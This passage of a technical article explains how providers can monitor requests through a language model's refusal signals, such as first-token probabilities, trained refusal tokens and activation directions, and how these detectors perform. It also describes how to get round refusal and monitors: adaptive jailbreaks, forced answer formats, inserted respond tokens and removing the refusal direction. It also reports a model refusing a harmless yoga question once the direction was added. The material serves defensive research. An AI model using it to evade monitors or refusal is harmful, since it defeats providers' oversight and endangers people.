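# Monitoring requests at runtime through a language model's internal refusal signals

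## What it means for a model to lean towards refusing

Companies that offer language models train them to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the numbers a model computes before it starts writing, making refusal likely after some requests and leaving it unlikely after others. A provider can read these numbers while the model runs, and can often measure a lean towards refusing even when the model goes on to answer. Monitoring through refusal signals means using that lean to select requests for further review.

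In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave a small open model the same request for a copyrighted passage 20 times, changing only the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The model refused 10 times, gave a partial answer 7 times and answered in full 3 times. Each full answer would have looked like an ordinary reply to the user and to a provider that checked only the text. Larsen tested 876 harmful requests on four open models this way, and for 18 to 28% of them, depending on the model, the outcome changed at least once in 20 runs. Part of this instability depends on how the replies are labelled. Another language model sorted them into refusals, partial answers and full answers, and if partial answers count as refusals, the average share of unstable requests falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

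A provider that knew how close the model had come to refusing could treat those three full answers differently from an answer about baking bread. It could hold the reply while a slower check runs, send the request to a less capable model, or log it for a person to review. Providers already have most of the tools for this. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company re-runs certain flagged requests on a weaker model, pauses the conversation if the user has turned off model switching, and blocks some requests outright. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes pauses of several seconds in the middle of a GPT-5.6 reply while a check runs. Today, external classifiers, which are separate models that score the text for harm, trigger all of these responses. A refusal signal could trigger the same responses or help decide when to run a classifier.

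### From a request to a first word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before a request reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the start of the reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer, the design behind current language models, then processes the text. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second component transforms each token's vector separately. The vectors at each layer and token are the model's activations.

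By the last marker of the template the model has processed the whole request and written nothing. Arditi and colleagues concentrate on the markers after the request for this reason, since whatever shapes the reply has to be present there. (They also found a single direction in the activations that largely controls refusal.) From the final activation at that point the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

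p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The model samples its first token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. As it approaches zero, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, and at higher settings it picks less likely tokens more often.

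A model can lean towards refusing even when its reply begins normally, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose only three openings are possible and their logits are 4 for "Sure", 3 for "Here" and 2 for "Sorry". The softmax gives "Sure" 67%, "Here" 24% and "Sorry" 9%. Now suppose a different request lowers the logit for "Sorry" to −3 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probability of "Sorry" falls to 0.07%. At temperature zero both replies begin with "Sure", but the probability of "Sorry" is more than a hundred times higher in the first case. The model already computes these probabilities to generate its reply, before the user sees any of it.

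### What safety training does to the opening

The models that researchers first studied refused in nearly fixed phrases. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A comparable Google model, Gemma-7b-1.1-IT, began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. Qi and colleagues also compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base models assigned to each token of harmful answers. Safety training had changed these probabilities a great deal over the first few tokens and much less after that.

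Qi and colleagues explain this by how the training works. In one stage the model imitates example replies written by people, and hardly anybody writes an example that starts to give harmful help and then breaks off to refuse. In a later stage the model is rewarded for replies it generates itself. Once those replies reliably open with a refusal, harmful continuations almost never come up, so the training has little to correct later in the reply. A refusal opening can also prevent most harmful answers without any safety training. A base model with no such training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but only 2.1% when its replies were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that begins this way usually continues as a refusal, and the base model had learned this pattern from ordinary writing.

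Training can make a model refuse by raising the probability of a few openings after harmful requests, but it may not raise it enough to produce a refusal every time. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) observed that a refusal is more probable after a toxic prompt than after a benign one, even when the model is still more likely to answer. This kind of monitoring relies on that difference. They estimated the probability of refusal by sampling 100 replies to each prompt and counting those that opened with a refusal phrase, then built a detector that needs less computation by using the logits of the first token. They write that it is "as though some part of the LLM wants to refuse", which is a figure of speech for a probability. "Hesitation" similarly means a raised chance of refusal alongside a reply that complies, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

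The opening of a reply is a weaker sign of whether a newer model will refuse, most clearly in reasoning models, which write out their working before the answer. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied small open models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the vast majority of their replies to harmful requests began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including replies that ended in a refusal. A refusal-related measure of the activations partly matched that of an ordinary chat model while the reasoning model read the request, then fell sharply at the first token it generated. A monitor that checked only whether the first word was "Sorry" would be nearly useless here, although one that read the activations a step earlier might not be. The first token still affects what follows. When the researchers forced the 8-billion-parameter model to begin with a single safety-related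 word, its rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 49.2% to 20.1%.

Even in ordinary chat models, checking only the first token can miss a refusal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that the first recognisable refusal token typically appears within the first 20 tokens.

Developers have also changed what they reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI adopted with GPT-5. The reward for a reply is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe reply gets nothing and a flat refusal gets little. A refusal that includes an explanation and a safe alternative can get a substantial reward. In the paper's example, GPT-5 opens with "Sorry", declines to give details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge,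 then points to the relevant safety standards and offers to draft a checklist. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in this direction in safety-training research. A monitor can therefore no longer assume that a reply that opens like a refusal is one, and whether the model refused now depends partly on how refusal is defined.

### Harmful, borderline or manipulated

A provider might want a monitor to establish any of three things about a request:

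- that it is harmful, meaning a full answer would help somebody do damage;
- that it is borderline, meaning it lies near the line between what the model answers and what it refuses;
- that it has been manipulated, meaning somebody has worked it up so that the model answers what it would otherwise refuse. Such a request is a jailbreak.

A request's harmfulness doesn't determine how close it is to the model's border between complying and refusing. Larsen found that 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, with fewer than 16 of 20 runs agreeing, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The self-harm requests were far from the border despite being harmful, while the copyright requests were right on it, though few people would call them more dangerous.

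How to interpret the refusal probability therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. A monitor for harm would flag requests with a high refusal probability. A monitor for borderline requests would flag those with a probability around one half, where the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply. Manipulation is harder to detect, because a jailbreak succeeds by making refusal unlikely and may weaken the signal the monitor relies on. Yang and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks often act early, by changing the model's internal assessment of whether a request is harmful. If so, a well-made jailbreak could look internally like a harmless request, and catching it would require comparison with some other measurement.

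Wording can shift the signal even without an attack. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on plain refusals, two versions of the pyrotechnics question that asked for the same information. The model fully answered the drier, more technical version and refused the one that sounded more like a plan, so its refusal probability there depended on more than the danger of the information.

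It is not clear how many requests fall in the middle. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) tested 300 requests on four large models and found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40 and 60%. Gondil takes this as a sign that models are rarely close to evenly split between refusing and answering. But the rates come mostly from three wordings of each request, and a share out of three can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so this design would leave the middle almost empty in any case. Larsen's 20 runs per request are better suited to the question, though they cover only models of 7 to 12 billion parameters.

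The requests a provider considers borderline may also differ from those that are borderline for the model. Anthropic trains its cybersecurity classifiers to separate four grades of use, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly benign, and blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. It can move that margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after Anthropic rewrote and retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often in testing. The provider sets this border by policy, so the requests near it are not necessarily the ones on which a model wavers between refusing and complying.

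### Who can read the signal

The provider can read the model's activations, logits and text because it runs the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, on their own machines can read them too. Nearly all the published research uses open-weight models.

Outside customers of a closed model usually get only its text. They can't see its activations, and token probabilities (called logprobs because they come as logarithms) have become scarce. OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove logprobs from requests to GPT-6 models whenever reasoning is on. Developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets software written for OpenAI call Claude ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the reply empty.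 Google has been the exception, with *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announcing logprobs of the chosen token and its top alternatives for Vertex AI customers. However, a developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still does.

A customer who can't see the model's probabilities can instead use Larsen's method and send the same request many times. This is slow and imprecise. If the model refuses a request half the time, estimating that rate from twenty replies gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

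### How to score a detector

Most refusal signals give each request a score, and the provider picks a threshold above which the monitor flags the request. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduces it.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A score that is no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Because AUROC averages over thresholds that no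 provider would use, it can make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Hu and colleagues prefer the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because most real requests are harmless.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates how well a detector tells two classes apart from how readily it raises the alarm. It calls the true-positive rate the hit rate and the false-positive rate the false-alarm rate, and defines two quantities:

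d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 when the detector does no better than chance, and increases as it separates the two classes better. The criterion, c, is positive when the detector leans towards not flagging and negative when it leans towards flagging.

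Take a monitor that screens 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher | 90 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | 2.93 | +0.18 |
| Lower | 95 of 100 | 100 of 1,000 | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The lower threshold catches five more harmful requests and flags 50 more harmless ones. The score still separates harmful from harmless requests equally well, so d′ stays the same and only c changes. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, this d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98.

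The formulas apply to any yes-or-no judgment, so each use has to define a hit. Gondil uses them to grade how well models predict their own refusals. A hit there means that the model predicted a refusal and then refused, whether or not the request was harmful. By that measure, Llama 3.1 405B had higher sensitivity than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but lower accuracy (80.0% against 88.9%), because its threshold was badly placed. Its criterion was −0.86, which means it predicted refusal far too readily.

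## Measuring the chance that the reply opens with a refusal

Generating many replies to a request and counting the refusals requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed for each request. Reading the probabilities of the first token adds almost no computation. This method fails when refusals don't begin in recognisable ways.

### Counting refusals in sampled replies

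Hu and colleagues first tested the compute-intensive method, scoring each prompt by the share of refusals among 100 replies from Llama 2. They used only 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts with toxicity labels.

At its best threshold, this score classified 80.5% of the prompts correctly. Using one reply per prompt instead of 100 gave 78%. When the false-positive rate was held to 1%, the 100-reply score caught no toxic prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute this to benign prompts that Llama 2 refuses almost every time. If all 100 replies to a benign prompt are refusals, it gets the highest possible score, and any threshold that avoids flagging it also misses every toxic prompt.

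Counting refusals is also too coarse when the model nearly always complies. Suppose the true chance of refusal is 0.1% for one request and 0.01% for another. The chance of seeing no refusals in 100 replies is about 90% for the first and 99% for the second, so both will usually score zero. Telling them apart would take thousands of replies.

### Adding up the refusal openers

The softmax gives these small probabilities directly, with no sampling error. The refusal-token probability is a sum over a chosen set of openers:

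P = sum of p(token) over all refusal openers

To check it against sampling, Hu and colleagues used "Sorry" as the only opener and split the 200 prompts at the median of each score. The two scores put 86% of the prompts on the same side. They then tested three openers separately, using logits because these worked better than probabilities:

| Score | Correct at best threshold | Toxic prompts caught at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
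| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals in 1 reply | 78.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals in 10 replies | 81.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusals in 100 replies | 80.5% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Logit of "Sorry" | 81.0% | 30% | 9% | 5% |
| Logit of "Cannot" | 75.5% | 45% | 13% | 10% |
| Logit of "I" | 78.5% | 47% | 31% | 24% |

With 100 benign prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows no false alarms, so one unusual prompt could change the last column a lot. Even so, a single logit did better than 100 sampled replies at the strict thresholds.

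Arditi and colleagues take the log-odds of the summed probability and call the result the refusal metric:

refusal metric = ln(P / (1 − P))

The logarithm makes differences between very small probabilities easier to see. In an invented example, the refusal openers have a combined probability of 3% for one request and 0.01% for another. The model will almost certainly comply with both, and on the ordinary scale both numbers are close to zero. Their log-odds are about −3.5 and −9.2. A request with a probability of 97% would score about +3.5, so the first two requests are nearly as far apart in log-odds as requests at 3% and 97%.

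A score of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. Arditi and colleagues cleaned their data by dropping harmful instructions that scored below zero and harmless ones that scored above it. To detect a raised chance of refusal when the model still complies, a monitor needs a threshold well below zero.

The tokens that typically open a refusal depend on the model. Arditi and colleagues averaged the first-token probabilities of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and found that its refusals generally began with "I". They needed only that token for the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For Alibaba's Qwen models, they added "As", the start of "As an AI".

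A recent variant in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares eight refusal tokens with eight compliance tokens, such as "Sure" and "Step", and uses the same sets for every model. This makes scores easier to compare between models, but the sets miss any opening that uses other tokens. They also count "I" towards refusal even when the reply would have been "I'd be happy to help".

### Learning the weights from examples

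Hu and colleagues' final detector, MULI (Moderation Using LLM Introspection), doesn't need a list of openers. It takes the first-token logits for the whole vocabulary, tens of thousands of numbers, and learns from labelled prompts which of them matter. For each token it computes the log-odds, ln p − ln(1 − p), and rescales the result using the mean and standard deviation from the training data. A weighted sum gives the score:

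score(x) = w · f(x) + b

Here f(x) is the list of rescaled log-odds for prompt x, w holds one weight per token, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

sum over training prompts of BCE(sigmoid(score(x)), y) + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The label y is 1 for a toxic prompt and 0 for a benign one. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), turns the score into a probability q. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −ln q for a toxic prompt and −ln(1 − q) for a benign one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. The last term pushes most weights towards zero, so the detector relies on relatively few tokens. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.001. At runtime the detector computes only one weighted sum beyond what the model has already computed, and it can block a prompt before the user sees any reply.

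They trained it on about 5,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested it on 362 toxic and 4,721 benign ones. They also trained and tested it on a relabelled part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. The comparison includes two external classifiers of the time, Meta's open model LlamaGuard and OpenAI's Moderation API.

| Detector | ToxicChat: toxic prompts caught at 1% false positives | ToxicChat: at 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M: at 1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M: at 0.1% |
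| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| LlamaGuard | 49.7% | 5.3% | 67.5% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 39.0% | 6.1% | 81.6% | 63.7% |

These results are from 2024, and external classifiers have changed since. The strictest figures also depend on very few prompts, since a false alarm rate of 0.1% on 4,721 prompts allows only four false alarms. But the advantage over LlamaGuard is large on both datasets, while the advantage over OpenAI's classifier nearly disappears on LMSYS-Chat-1M, where the toxic prompts are more blatant. OpenAI's classifier scored 71.5% of them above 0.5, compared with 14.9% of those in ToxicChat.

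The logarithm mattered a great deal. When Hu and colleagues gave the regression raw probabilities instead of log-odds, the share of toxic ToxicChat prompts it caught at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 42.5% to 0.3%. With raw logits, it caught 45.0%, slightly more than with log-odds.

The detector caught fewer toxic prompts when it had been trained on prompts from a different source. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it caught 42.5% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat when trained on that dataset, but 33.4% when trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The drop was larger on LMSYS-Chat-1M, from 66.9% when trained on that dataset to 31.3% when trained on ToxicChat. OpenAI's classifier caught more than twice as many of the same prompts as the ToxicChat-trained version. On a third dataset that neither version had trained on, both caught about 25%, compared with about 15% for each external classifier. A provider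 would therefore do well to train the detector on its own traffic.

MULI may not need much training data to start detecting toxic prompts. With ten training prompts, only one of them toxic, it detected 13.8% of toxic ToxicChat prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate. With fifty, it detected 32.0%, and the figure then stayed at around 30% until the training set reached several thousand prompts.

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, made the detector less effective. The detector built on Llama 2 7B caught 43.9% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate, while one built on a quantized version of the same model caught 18.2%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the detection rate fell from 46.1% to 24.0%. A provider that serves a quantized model therefore can't assume that the full model's results apply to it.

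Hu and colleagues also found that MULI works better on models with stronger safety training, measured by how often each model resisted the human-written jailbreaks in HarmBench, a standard set of attack tests. This fits the idea that MULI detects a lean towards refusing. But a detector built on GPT-2, an old model with no refusal training, still caught 9.4% of toxic prompts at 0.1% false positives, more than LlamaGuard did. The regression must therefore also be using other traces of the prompt's subject or style. The learned weights fit the idea only partly too. In the detector trained on all the ToxicChat examples, "Unable" and "Cannot" were in the top 1% of weights, while the weight for "Sorry" was close to zero.

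Most of the errors were borderline cases. The benign prompts with the highest scores were sexual or suggestive, such as "Tell me something risque". Toxic prompts with low scores included very long texts with a little harmful content and jailbreaks that didn't look like jailbreaks. One asked for the best version of "Walter whites recipe", an allusion to a fictional drug maker. ToxicChat's test set contains 91 jailbreaks that users had tried, but Hu and colleagues did not run adversarial attacks against the detector or test a model with its safety training removed.

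### Training a token to carry the signal

A company that trains its own model can choose how refusals open. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) puts a special "refuse" token in front of every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token in front of every other reply. The model learns to generate one of the two before it writes anything else. The softmax probability of the refuse token is then the score, regardless of how the refusal is worded.

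The developer can also use the refuse token to control how often the model refuses. The software inserts the token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold, and the model usually then refuses. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining. Adding a constant to the token's logit has a similar effect.

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 harmless requests that resemble refused ones. They tested it on 1,000 requests it should refuse and 379 look-alikes it should answer. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of those 1,000 requests that the model refused and the share of its refusals that were correct (1 is perfect). Training with the token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 before they adjusted any threshold. The share of look-alikes refused fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. This drop depended on the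 look-alikes in the training data, since a model trained with the token but without them refused 32.9% of the test look-alikes.

They also split the refuse token into five, one each for safety, incomplete questions, questions with no determinate answer, requests the model cannot carry out, and requests that treat the model as a person. Setting a threshold of 0.1 for two of these categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946 and barely changed the share of look-alike requests refused (11.6% to 11.9%). With a single general token, the same threshold raised that share to 22.8%. A provider could use separate tokens to monitor safety refusals without also collecting every incomplete question.

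Little of this improvement came from harmful requests. The model refused 99.2% of requests in the safety category without the token and 99.5% with it. The experiment therefore shows better control over refusals in general, but does not establish whether a trained token detects harm better than an ordinary opener does.

The model's reply doesn't always match the token. After the refuse token, the model refused in 1,019 cases and answered in 29. After the respond token, it answered in 277 cases and refused in 46, or about one in seven. The probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Across different thresholds, the predicted and actual shares of refused replies differed by 0.27 on average, and by 0.23 after a temperature adjustment. A provider can use these probabilities to rank requests, but a value of 0.3 doesn't reliably mean a 30% chance of refusal.

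Jain and colleagues assume that users are not trying to attack the system. They point out that anyone able to insert the respond token could push the model towards answering, so an interface has to prevent users from inserting either token.

### Predicting the whole reply from one step

Later work applied first-token reading to newer models, partly to save money. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) wanted to stop a model before it used computation on stock replies such as refusals and "You're welcome!". They recorded the log-probabilities of the first token for about 3,000 chats. They then classified each chat as a refusal, thanks, a greeting or ordinary conversation, based on its three nearest neighbours, the chats with the most similar log-probabilities.

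F1 for refusals was 0.997 or 0.998 on three small models, including Gemma 3 1B. It was 0.987 on GPT-4o and 0.995 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though those services return only the 20 most likely tokens. For two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 8B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty thinking section and read the first token after it. F1 was 0.999 on both.

The design probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The refusal class came from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, and the ordinary chats came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so few requests were borderline. Each harmful request appeared both on its own and at the end of a conversation, so near-copies could end up in both the training and test data. The labels recorded which kind of request each chat contained, without a check that the model had refused.

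Most of the ordinary chats that came out close to the refusals had something missing. For example, one asked the model to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it. In another test, Kainan and Zychlinski told the models in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) not to give out a recipe for Black Forest cake. When a user then asked for the recipe, the first-token pattern moved towards the refusals. The signal therefore picks up requests that the model won't or can't fulfil for any reason, not only because they are harmful.

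### Checking whether the refusal probability is stable

All of these scores use the refusal probability directly, and a successful jailbreak lowers it. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) instead measures how much the probability changes when the request is altered slightly, and finds that it changes more for jailbroken requests than for benign ones.

Gradient Cuff has two steps. It first samples ten replies and flags the request if more than half of them are refusals. If not, it adds a small random vector to the numerical representation of every token in the request, samples ten more replies and records how much the share of refusals has changed. It repeats this for ten random vectors and combines the results into an estimate of the slope:

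slope = sum over the random vectors u of [(F(x + μu) − F(x)) / μ] × u

F is the share of replies that are not refusals, x is the request and μ is the size of the disturbance, 0.02 in the main experiments. The method flags the request if the length of this slope vector exceeds a threshold. The procedure takes up to 10 × 11 = 110 replies per request. Generating them in parallel reduces the delay, and Hu, Chen and Ho report that ten times as many replies took 1.3 times as long.

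They tested it on 100 harmful instructions, each disguised by six attack methods, and on 100 benign prompts:

| Model and method | Jailbreaks caught | Benign prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B, first step only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, both steps | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, LlamaGuard 2 | 76.0% | 4.0% |
| Vicuna 7B, first step only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, both steps | 74.3% | 3.4% |
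| Vicuna 7B, LlamaGuard 2 | 77.3% | 4.0% |

The second step helped most on Vicuna, an open model with weaker refusals, but it may partly measure sampling noise. A share estimated from ten replies is rough unless the true value is near 0 or 1, and dividing by 0.02 magnifies the error fifty times. A request that the model refuses a fifth of the time would show a steep slope even if the disturbances had no effect. The second step would then partly be detecting requests with an intermediate refusal probability, which is still useful but could be done with less computation by other means.

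Hu, Chen and Ho also adapted three of the attacks to the defence. One, which needs only the model's replies, cut the detection rate on Vicuna from 69.4% to 35.6%. The other two made little difference on Vicuna. On Llama 2, the detection rate fell by at most about five percentage points.

Another approach, which needs less compute, uses the spread of the first-token probabilities. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed that a benign prompt usually leaves one or two strong candidates for the first token, while a successful jailbreak leaves more. They trained a classifier on the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions. On Llama 2, it caught at least 99.75% of jailbreaks from two attack methods and wrongly flagged at most 0.25% of benign prompts. On Vicuna 13B, it caught 79% to 99% of jailbreaks,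 depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged about 12% of benign prompts.

When only the top five tokens were available, Candogan and colleagues used the first 25 positions instead. This version caught 91.2% of jailbreaks on GPT-4o-mini but also flagged 13.3% of benign prompts, too many for a monitor that screens all traffic. The classifier also needs examples of successful attacks, and the main tests used the same attack methods as its training data. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) similarly flags prompts for which the model's confidence in its first token is unusually low. It adds a short instruction before the prompt and rescales the logits to widen the gap between jailbreaks and benign prompts.

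### Where the first token misleads

In many models, the first word of a refusal does not identify it as one. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals to harmful requests opened with "I'm sorry, but I". In the examples it traces, "sorry" is the third token and the word that declines, such as "cannot", is the seventh. A monitor that checks only the first token gets "I", which also opens many answers. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how often refusals and answers share a first word. It compares harmful requests that Llama and Gemma 2 models refused with jailbroken versions of the same requests that they answered. In about 10% of pairs, the two replies began with the same word.

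Refusals for different reasons can also have different openers. When Qwen3-1.7B declines a question because it lacks the knowledge, it nearly always starts with "As of my knowledge cutoff", according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). Arditi and colleagues' list of refusal openers for earlier Qwen models includes "As". Using that list on Qwen3-1.7B would count such replies to questions about recent events as safety refusals.

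Partial compliance is hard to measure this way because a reply can begin one way and continue another. Many of the 29 replies that Jain and colleagues' model gave after a refuse token did this. When asked for its opinion on climate change, the model first said it had no personal opinions and then summarised the scientific consensus. Models that OpenAI trains on safe completions, which decline one part of a request and help with another, should produce more such replies. A single probability at the start can't describe these replies well.

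Requiring a particular answer format can hide the signal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with each question in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. Even for questions that Llama refused in most open-ended runs, the most likely first token in the multiple-choice version was nearly always a letter, and the probability of a refusal opener stayed near zero. The models also chose the correct letter about as often for these questions as for ones they never refused.

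The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of the effect, whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message. When the researchers disabled ten of the attention components that promote the answer letters in Llama, the probability of the refusal opener rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling ten randomly chosen components in the same layers had almost no effect. Llama's activations for multiple-choice questions also resembled its activations for harmless requests, so a monitor that read the refusal direction at that point would have had much the same problem. Requests for other fixed formats, such as a bare number or structured data, may suppress the opener in the same way.

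With reasoning models, it is unclear which token should count as the first. The models that Yang and colleagues studied usually began their reasoning with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Kainan and Zychlinski avoid this problem by using an empty thinking section, but that measures what the model would do without reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that the reasoning itself affects whether the model refuses. For some prompts, the outcome varied widely between runs but was almost fixed once a particular chain of reasoning was complete. For those prompts, a measurement taken before the reasoning can't predict the outcome.

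A provider that waits to read the first token of the answer must generate the whole chain of reasoning before it can act, which takes more compute. The refusal signal may also have weakened by then. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracks refusal through the reasoning with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the probe's refusal score stayed about as high during the reasoning as in safer models from the same family, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer.

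## Measuring refusal in the model's activations

A model's activations at earlier layers and tokens can show a tendency to refuse even when the first word of its reply does not. The usual method is to find the refusal direction, the direction in activation space that separates refused requests from answered ones, and measure how far along it a new request's activations lie.

### Finding the direction

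Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. They ran the model on each instruction and recorded the activation vector at one layer and one token. They then averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one mean from the other, a method called difference in means:

r = mean activation for harmful requests − mean activation for harmless requests

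Dividing r by its length gives a vector of length 1, written r̂. The score of a new request with activation h is its projection onto that vector:

score = h · r̂

This example uses three numbers, although real activations contain thousands. The harmful mean is (2, 1, 0) and the harmless mean is (0, 1, 1). The difference is (2, 0, −1), its length is √5, or about 2.24, and r̂ is about (0.89, 0, −0.45). The second number has the same mean in both groups, so it doesn't affect the score. A new request with activation (1.5, 1, 0.2) scores (1.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1) / 2.24, or about 1.25. The harmful mean scores about 1.79 and the harmless mean about −0.45, so the new request's score is about three quarters of the way from the harmless mean's to the harmful mean's.

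Some researchers instead use the cosine similarity, which divides the projection by the length of the request's activation vector. In the example, this gives 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the harmful mean and −0.32 for the harmless mean. Doubling every number in the activation would double the projection but leave the cosine unchanged. This makes the cosine easier to compare between layers, where activations can differ a lot in length, but it discards any information in the length.

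The two groups can also be defined by whether the model refuses. Epifantsev and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for requests the model answered from the mean for requests it refused. This difference is closer to what a refusal monitor is meant to measure, since a direction built from harmful and harmless requests may reflect harmfulness as much as refusal.

The recipe gives a different direction for every combination of layer and token. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the request, which makes 160 candidates. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They chose the direction whose removal most lowered the log-odds of refusal on the harmful instructions, among those that met two conditions. Adding the direction had to make refusal more likely than not on the harmless instructions, and removing it had to leave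 the model's predictions on them nearly unchanged. The search took about an hour for the largest models.

### Evidence that the direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the chosen direction from a model's activations lowered its average refusal log-odds on the harmful validation instructions to between −4.2 and −14.4, depending on the model. The highest of these averages corresponds to a refusal probability of about 1.4%. The models normally refused nearly all of a separate set of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction removed, they refused less and produced more unsafe answers.

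Adding the direction instead raised the average log-odds of refusal on harmless instructions to between +0.13 and +7.7, equivalent to probabilities between about 53% and more than 99.9%. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The intervention was also fairly specific to refusal. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse.

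### Why it may still be a poor detector

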